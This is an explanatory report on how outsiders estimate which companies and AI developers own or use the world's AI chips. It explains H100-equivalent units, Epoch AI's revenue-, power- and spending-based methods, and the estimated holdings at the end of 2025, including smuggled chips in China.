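# Who holds the world's AI computing power: estimates by company, from "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" to today

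## What "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" mean, and how compute is counted

In the AI industry, compute means the computing power available to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which do very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's, called GPUs (graphics processing units) after the graphics chips they descend from. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A leading AI developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

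Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. They are the largest data center companies, known as hyperscalers, and almost none of them publishes how many chips it has. Anyone who wants to know which companies could train the next large model has to rely on outsiders' estimates, which are based on chipmakers' accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Outsiders count different things, in units that have changed over the years, so two figures for the same company can differ widely without either being wrong.

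### The 2023 labels

Patel and Nishball (2023) split the AI industry into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor" in *Google Gemini Eats The World*. The article appeared on August 28, 2023, in the newsletter of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. They described access to compute as "a bimodal distribution", meaning that companies cluster at two levels, with few in between.

Patel and Nishball counted as GPU-rich a handful of firms with more than 20,000 A100 or H100 chips, Nvidia's top models of 2020 and 2022. They expected researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta to have the most chips per person. They also expected a few of these firms, along with several Chinese ones, to pass 100,000 chips by the end of 2024. Chip counts had already become a recruiting tool. Meta, which they expected to own the second-largest number of H100s in the world, was advertising this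 to potential hires.

The GPU-poor included startups and open-source researchers, but also some well-known companies. Patel and Nishball named Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Together, which offers tools and computing for them, and Databricks, a data-software company that had bought the model developer MosaicML for $1.3 billion. Each had thousands of H100s on the way. Patel and Nishball still considered them perhaps the poorest of all, because they had few chips relative to their number of first-rate researchers and the demand they hoped to serve. The label therefore depended partly on a company's ambitions. The article also called European startups and government-backed European supercomputers completely uncompetitive.

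Epoch AI lists the H100's launch price as $34,000. At that price, the 20,000 needed to count as GPU-rich would have cost $680 million, not including servers, buildings or electricity. Hugging Face and Together had raised a few hundred million dollars between them.

Patel and Nishball argued that the GPU-poor were wasting effort by adapting models on chips with too little memory and by climbing leaderboards that rewarded style. They expected the world to have more than 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, and predicted that what the GPU-poor could do commercially would then be "mostly irrelevant." Their chip counts could be right even if this forecast about competition is wrong.

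Patel and Nishball called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world because of its TPUs. The supporting chart, which shows advanced chips added each quarter, is behind the newsletter's paywall, but the free text gives its assumptions. They generously assumed that OpenAI's stock of GPUs would grow fourfold over two years. For Google, they counted only the newest large TPU and left out the older generation, the smaller TPUv5e and all the GPUs that Google used itself. These assumptions favor OpenAI, so Google's lead is probably real. The free text gives thresholds and a ranking, but no chip count for any single company.

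### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips ignores differences in their computing power. The threshold of 20,000 "A/H100" chips treats A100s and H100s as equal, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022 with the combined computing power of 67,855 H100s, or about 0.32 H100s per A100. A firm with 20,000 A100s therefore met the threshold with less than a third of the compute of a firm with 20,000 H100s. Chip counts also distort comparisons between chipmakers. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66% of the computing capacity, so its average chip was about twice as fast as the average chip from other makers.

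Estimators now mostly deal with this by converting every chip into H100s. Epoch AI defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e, as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

For a mixed fleet, one does this for each type of chip and adds up the results. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the maximum on its datasheet, as 1,979 trillion operations a second. An 8-bit number is stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that is good enough for much AI work. As a rough rule, halving the number of digits doubles the speed, and in 16-bit arithmetic the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second.

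Many chips run faster when a set share of the numbers are zeros that they can skip. Manufacturers often advertise this "sparse" speed, which is higher than the "dense" speed the chip reaches without skipping zeros. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists 1,299 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second for its Trainium2 chip and 2,563 trillion sparse ones. Mistakenly using the sparse figure would roughly double an estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 computing power.

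Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. For the Trainium2 the ratio is 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66, so one million equal about 656,000 H100e. A million chips can therefore mean very different amounts of computing power, depending on the type. Nvidia's newer GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The table shows how many chips of each kind equal 100,000 H100e.

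| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium (first generation) | 0.10 | about 1,036,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | about 317,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 152,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | about 43,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 2.5 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate converted chips into H100 equivalents using their 16-bit speeds, whereas later figures use 8-bit speeds. The 2024 estimate put Google's TPUs alone at the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. For many chips the switch makes little difference. The Trainium2, for example, goes from 0.67 of an H100 to 0.66. But the first Trainium does 191 trillion operations a second in both formats, so it falls from 0.19 to 0.10. Any older chip that is no faster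 at 8 bits also counts for half as much as before. The 2024 figures are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, and a growth rate calculated between them partly reflects the change of unit, most of all for companies with many old chips of their own design.

### What peak speed leaves out

H100e measures only arithmetic performance. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, according to Epoch AI, but still counts as exactly one H100e. Epoch AI's sales data also put the two chips in a single category.

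Memory matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, it could do about 590 8-bit operations (1,979 ÷ 3.35). A single user's request needs only about two operations for each one-byte (8-bit) parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a chip that serves one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Operators reduce the waiting by processing hundreds of requests together, so that each fetch serves them all. But each request also needs its own memory to store intermediate results from the conversation so far (the "KV cache"), and long conversations fill the memory before the batch is large enough to keep the chip busy.

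Some chips compare quite differently with the H100 when measured by memory speed. One million Trainium2s, each with a memory speed of 2.9 trillion bytes a second, are equivalent to 656,000 H100s for work limited by arithmetic speed, but to about 866,000 for work limited by memory speed.

The H100e figure also doesn't account for how chips are connected. Large models run on many chips at once, and an H100 exchanges data at 450 gigabytes a second within its group of eight but only 50 with chips outside it, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia sells the newer GB300 in groups of 72. Nexithon Technologies, summarising Epoch AI's work, reports that this gives each chip about 1.9 times the capacity of same-generation chips in groups of eight.

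Software can change real output even more. Nvidia reported, according to IT-Online, that updates to one of its software libraries made the GB200 up to five times faster within four months on work that needs quick responses, though the typical gain was presumably smaller. Two AI infrastructure companies, WEKA and Nebius, gave a machine with eight Nvidia chips a shared store for context it had already processed. Nexithon Technologies reports that the machine then produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. Without the store, 60% of its work reading prompts had gone into text it had already processed.

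A system's output also depends on how many requests it serves at once, and an owner who promises fast answers gives up most of the theoretical output. In a November 2026 test by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, an Nvidia Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, and about 800 while serving five, a sixtyfold difference. Under the heavier load, each user got 32 tokens a second, compared with 161 under the lighter one, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

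Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index on November 9, 2026, to address these omissions. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as by arithmetic. The index holds the workload fixed and uses the GB300 as its unit. It models the trade-off between the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed each user sees and the total output per chip. Li's main case is agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, calling tools and rereading a growing record of what it has done. This pattern strains memory most. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, another SemiAnalysis article, state that such work now dominates inference traffic.

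On agentic work, one GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Suppose one company owns 100,000 H100s and another owns 40,000 GB300s. Both have 100,000 H100e. In the index's unit, the first company has the equivalent of 4,000 GB300s and the second has 40,000, so the second could serve ten times as much agentic work. The ratio of 25 comes from a model and deserves some suspicion, but a separate benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave a similar result. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the benchmark put the GB300 about 20 times ahead of Hopper, the H100's generation.

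In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do almost 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agentic work as a year before. So H100e figures understate both how fast the industry's ability to serve AI agents is growing and the position of companies whose chips are mostly new.

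The index covers only inference, and its ratios depend on the workload Li chose to model, so it does not replace H100e. Peak speed is a better guide for training, which usually keeps the arithmetic units much busier. Anyone with a chip count and a datasheet can also recompute H100e, and the public ownership estimates use that unit. H100e works well for estimating how much hardware a company has, but estimating how many agents the company could run requires knowing which chips make up the total.

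### Sold, owned, operating, used

Even in a common unit, a company's compute can mean several things. Estimates of chips sold start from the makers' accounts. Epoch AI counts most chips when the maker records the revenue, which happens on delivery to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Chips in Nvidia's own unsold stock are not counted. Most makers do not disclose how many chips they sell, so these estimates are uncertain. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million, after replacing inferences from one large Amazon project with Amazon's own disclosures. At 0.66 H100e per chip, this lowered the estimate by some 720,000 H100e.

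"Chips owned" counts those same chips by the company that controls them. Epoch AI uses "owned" informally, since outside investors own part of some data centers and others are collateral for loans. A rented chip counts for the cloud company that rents it out.

Fewer chips are operating than have been sold, because installing a cluster takes weeks or months after delivery and chips sit in warehouses when a site has no power. Even a short delay matters when the stock is growing fast. If the total number sold grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and every chip starts operating three months after its sale, the operating stock is about 21% smaller than the total sold.

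The number of chips a developer uses can differ from the number it owns. OpenAI runs mostly on chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a "neocloud", a younger company that mainly rents out AI chips), and Anthropic mostly on chips owned by Amazon and Google. Google's chips serve its AI division, Google DeepMind, but also its search and advertising systems and its cloud customers, so the company's total is a poor measure of the computing power available to DeepMind.

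Suppose Nvidia delivers 40,000 GB300s, or 100,000 H100e, to a server assembler in March. Nvidia's sales figures include them immediately, and an ownership estimate based on sales may already credit them to Oracle, the eventual buyer. Oracle receives the finished racks in May, gets power to the building in August, and rents everything to OpenAI. Adding Oracle's holdings to OpenAI's compute would then count the same chips twice.

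The 2023 labels described which companies had access to GPUs, whether or not they owned them. Patel and Nishball called OpenAI and Anthropic GPU-rich, although both ran largely on other companies' hardware and would look GPU-poor in a table of chip owners.

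## Estimating who owns the chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but not how many chips it sold or which companies ended up with them. Estimators work out both in four steps:

1. They divide a chipmaker's revenue by the price of its chips to get the number sold.
2. They split those chips among the buyers, using analysts' figures and the chipmaker's remarks about its customers.
3. They add the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.
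4. They check the result against each company's capital spending (its outlay on buildings and equipment) and its known data centers.

### From revenue to a number of chips

In October 2024 Epoch AI published an estimate of this kind covering February 2022 to July 2024. For simplicity, the researchers treated every chip sold in the first year as an A100 and every later one as an H100. In the H100 period Nvidia's data center revenue came to $96.4 billion. Epoch AI assumed that 81% to 86% of this paid for chips and the rest for networking equipment, and that an H100 cost $20,000 to $40,000. The middle values give:

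$96.4 billion × 0.835 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 2.7 million H100s

Nvidia's data center revenue in the A100 year was $15 billion. Between 70% and 83% of that came from chips sold at $10,000 to $15,000 each, which implies sales of about 920,000 A100s. Those equal about 290,000 H100e and bring the total to about 3 million H100e.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the assumed price per chip. The H100 count falls to 2 million at $40,000 a chip and rises to 4 million at $20,000. Another outside estimate, posted in November 2024, assumed about $25,000 of revenue per chip and estimated that Nvidia sold around 4 million chips in 2024 alone. Epoch AI later estimated that year's sales of Hopper-generation chips (95% of the units Nvidia sold) at about 2.7 million, which implies roughly $40,000 of data center revenue per chip.

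Epoch AI's newer estimates rely less on such averages. They start from Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware alone, which Epoch AI lists as $102.3 billion out of $115.3 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Epoch AI then splits that revenue by chip model, using what Nvidia tells investors about each generation's sales.

### Dividing the chips among buyers

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. These shares are a poor guide to who owns the chips, because many direct customers are firms such as Dell and Supermicro that build servers for other companies. Nvidia's remarks to investors are more useful. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

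Estimators need analysts' figures to separate one company's chips from another's. The best-known set comes from the consultancy Omdia, which estimated purchases of Hopper chips in 2024. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, reported most of the numbers, and Epoch AI's methodology gives the figure for Oracle.

| Buyer | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Implied share of Nvidia's total revenue |
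|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 | |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% |

Epoch AI uses these numbers only as proportions, since Omdia's total for Nvidia is well below its own, perhaps because Omdia counted only part of the year. Omdia's counts for the five US hyperscalers add up to 1,199,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that the five companies provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share is 485 ÷ 1,199 × 45%, or 18%. These shares would stay the same if Omdia undercounted all five companies by the same proportion, but an error in one company's count would change them.

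Bloomberg's analysts estimated similar figures: 19% for Microsoft, 9.3% for Meta, 7.5% for Amazon and 5.6% for Google. Epoch AI took rounded averages of the two sets and divided them by 0.88, the data center division's share of Nvidia's revenue, assuming that hyperscalers buy no gaming chips. The results are about 21% of data center revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

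A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, since hyperscalers pay less per chip. Let d be their discount and h their share of the market. If everyone else pays a price P, hyperscalers pay P × (1 − d), and the average price is P × (1 − hd). Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price gives the correction:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. A hyperscaler whose spending would buy 100,000 chips at the average price gets 103,000 to 106,000. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest buyer received 12% to 25% of Nvidia's sales, or 360,000 to 750,000 of the 3 million H100e.

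The November 2024 estimate avoided relying on Nvidia's prices by starting from Meta's statement that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. Microsoft seemed to have 25% to 50% more, which gives 750,000 to 900,000. The author assumed that Google spent twice as much on TPUs as on Nvidia chips, with the same performance per dollar, and got 1 million to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's calculation, which stops five months earlier, also put Google first, but this is only weak support because both estimates used much of the same evidence.

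Epoch AI had no new analysts' figures for 2025, so it adjusted customers' 2024 shares of Nvidia's data center revenue to fit Nvidia's statements. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together accounted for 37%, and Oracle for less than 8%, which put the four below 45%. Nvidia was now reporting about 50% for them, so Epoch AI raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and Oracle to 7% or 8%, and left Microsoft at 21%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for all five hyperscalers, including Meta, so Epoch AI scaled their shares down to a combined 53%.

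### Chips that companies design for themselves

Until 2026, Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips, though they rented some out. Estimating who owned these chips therefore didn't require dividing them among buyers, but the chips are hard to count. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and sells it the finished chips. Broadcom's accounts show that Google spent about $12–13 billion on them in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025.

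The 2024 estimate relied on two research firms. TechInsights inferred production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory makers. SemiAnalysis reported that Google's TPU data centers drew more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI converted that figure into the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s by assuming the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as one older model, the TPUv4.

Epoch AI leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design because the volumes are far smaller than Google's or Amazon's. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so the estimate of its total is somewhat too low.

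### Checking against spending and data centers

Capital spending is a useful check on the estimates for Meta and Microsoft, because both rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%. When it instead started from total capital spending and worked down to chips, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with 13% and 21% in its main estimate. Each percentage point was worth about $2 billion in 2025, so this check can catch a large error but can't determine the shares to within a few points.

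Estimating chip ownership from spending works less well for Google and Amazon. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025 and Meta $72 billion, but an unknown part of Google's money went into buildings and servers for TPUs. Amazon's spending includes warehouses.

Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta, which suggests it accounted for 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7% or 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its money on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. That is about half of Oracle's estimated purchases, which seems plausible for its biggest project.

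The same check helps identify doubtful press reports. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 a chip. Complete racks, including networking, usually cost less than $50,000 a chip. The sum either covered more than those chips or included buildings and other equipment.

Epoch AI based its estimate for CoreWeave on the company's power capacity. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the extra 290 megawatts by the extra 197,000 chips gives 1,472 watts of IT power (the draw of the computing equipment alone) per H100 or H200, about twice the chip's own rating. CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts in 2025 but continued to report its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models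 as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and arrived at 781,000 H100e in operation. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet plugged in bring the total to 852,000.

Two further checks support this figure. If the ratio of compute to power matches Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene, 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

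### Holdings at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of who owned them, with the 90% intervals it has published.

| Owner | Compute (million H100e) | Share of total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | TPUs only: 3.1–4.5 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% | |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11% | |
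| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 0.81–0.87 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | just over 1 | just over 5% | |
| All others, including smuggled chips | about 3.4 | 17% | |

Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million H100e according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is based on the capacity of its two big data centers in Memphis, so it excludes chips that had arrived but were not yet running. The last row covers dozens of smaller neoclouds, state-backed projects outside the US, research labs and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training.

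CoreWeave's interval is narrow because the company reports its electrical power, but the interval does not cover every assumption. If CoreWeave bought newer chips than the average customer, the true figure could lie outside it. When two companies' intervals overlap, their order is not necessarily in doubt. Epoch AI points out that two hyperscalers' intervals for Nvidia chips both include uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies own more, and their order may stay the same.

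These shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data for that quarter were not final. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd large sites Epoch AI tracks equal about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide in July 2026. This implies a rough total of 44 million H100e, though some of those sites were still under construction. Probably around half of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 was therefore too new to appear in the ownership estimates. Checking those estimates against known large sites would also miss about 73% of the compute.

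### Common errors

Purchases of Nvidia chips are a poor measure of a company's total compute because they leave out other chips, such as Google's TPUs. Google came last among the large US companies in DCD's list of Nvidia purchases, and second to last once Omdia's figure for Oracle is added. With TPUs included, it is first by a wide margin.

Omdia's figure for Meta also conflicts with Meta's own plans. In January 2024 the company said it would buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 Omdia counted. That would be 12.5% of all Hoppers sold, using Epoch AI's total of 2.7 million. But Meta never confirmed carrying out the plan, and it may have bought fewer Hoppers and more of the next generation. An announced purchase is a reason to widen the estimated range for a company, but it does not show that the chips were delivered.

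Chip counts can mislead even when all the chips are Nvidia's. By Omdia's count, ByteDance and Tencent each bought slightly more Hoppers than Meta. But according to Epoch AI, most of the roughly one million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China in 2024 were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their total computing power at only about 220,000 H100e. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 H100s. ByteDance therefore probably got much less compute than Meta from a similar number of chips.

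Double counting is harder to spot. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. Comparing the sum of all owners' chips with total sales reveals this kind of error.

As of 2026, estimators also can no longer assume that Google owns all TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke of a gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt means roughly 600,000 chips, at about 1,700 watts of IT power each. At 2.3 H100e per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's total stock at the end of 2025. Crediting these chips to Google would overstate its holdings and make Anthropic appear to own almost nothing. Broadcom's shipments are still good evidence of how many TPUs exist, but estimators now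 need separate evidence of who bought them.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace to an owner, since everyone involved has a reason to hide them. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI estimated total smuggled computing power in two ways. The first started with publicly alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each might handle, and gave 700,000.

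Combined, the two methods give 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had estimated 452,000. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's market calculation both drew on earlier work by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank.

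Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold them to another buyer. Accounting for smuggling moves them from "Other" to China. Epoch AI assumes that none of them came from the stock it credits to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

### China's 5% and 10%

Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's import data, updated in November 2026, put about 10% of all compute since 2022 in China. Smuggling probably explains most of the gap.

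Just over 5% of 20 million is about 1.1 million H100e. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or a 9% share. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate would put its share at 7% and 13%. The 10% figure is well within this range.

Trade records can also reveal hardware missing from sellers' accounts. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Chinese customs data could therefore include servers that an estimate based on Nvidia's declared customers would place elsewhere.

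The two figures also differ in that the import data show where chips are, regardless of who owns them, and run into 2026. Chinese production in 2026 is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output for the year at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. The import data place 72% of compute in the US, which is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence. Hyperscalers have data centers abroad, and other companies own chips in the US.

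A third figure, 15%, comes from Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters as of May 2025. The data cover clusters that researchers could identify, so the figure depends partly on which owners publicize their machines. The right figure is 5% for chips that Chinese companies acquired through official channels, and something near 10% is a better guess for the hardware actually in China. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

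## Estimating how much compute each AI developer uses

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because both rent nearly all their chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

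Ownership figures overstate how much compute Google's and Meta's AI developers use. Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's fleet. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram, which leaves fewer for its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published AI Chip Users, a dataset that covers these four developers and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX that was formerly xAI. It counts operating chips that a developer can use for research, training and inference, including chips that are idle at times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculations, which start from data on a developer's electricity or its cloud bill where available, and otherwise from the parent company's chip fleet.

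### From electrical power

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips draw the power, and OpenAI doesn't disclose this. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the same mix that Nvidia sold outside China, allowing half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's recorded sale and its operation.

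With its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip. That gives:

(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 946 H100e per megawatt

1,900 megawatts × 946 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

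The full model also includes older A100s, which deliver much less compute per watt, and allows for errors in the disclosed figure. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

The biggest risk to the estimate is that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts might cover everything in the buildings, including cooling, and not just IT power. In that case, the estimate could fall to just over 1 million. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, since the technology industry usually quotes IT power.

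### From spending

Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic in 2024, so it uses press reports of the company's cloud bills: $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A yearly bill reflects the average fleet during the year, and a fast-growing company has far more chips in December than in January. With smooth growth between the two years, Anthropic would have been spending at a rate of about $4 billion a year when 2024 ended. Epoch AI assumes that growth sped up during 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion. It divides this by the cost of renting one H100e for the 8,760 hours in a year:

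$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The hourly price is an educated guess. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, but Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. The same spending would rent 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour or 163,000 at $2.50. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e.

Estimators can try both methods for OpenAI, because the press has also reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

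| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by 6%, but for 2024 the spending method's estimate is about a third higher. The intervals overlap in both years, so the estimates are consistent with each other. But the power method implies that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while the spending method implies 3.2-fold growth. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI stated its capacity at the end of each year, whereas the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

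The close match for 2025 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since Epoch AI read OpenAI's gigawatt figures as IT power partly because that fits the spending estimate better.

### The five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
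| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals overlap too much to tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranked first. If the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. The same calculation gives OpenAI about a 90% chance of being ahead of Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident of this, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. DeepMind was probably ahead of Anthropic too, with a probability close to 80%, but the order of Anthropic and Meta is little better than a guess.

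SpaceXAI was almost certainly behind OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, since the top of its interval is below the bottom of theirs. It was probably also behind Meta. Its interval is narrow because nearly all its chips were in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed a lot about them. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by December 31. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

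OpenAI's figure is also not fully comparable with Anthropic's. Epoch AI counts the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their customers as Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its customers, because OpenAI did not pay for those. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

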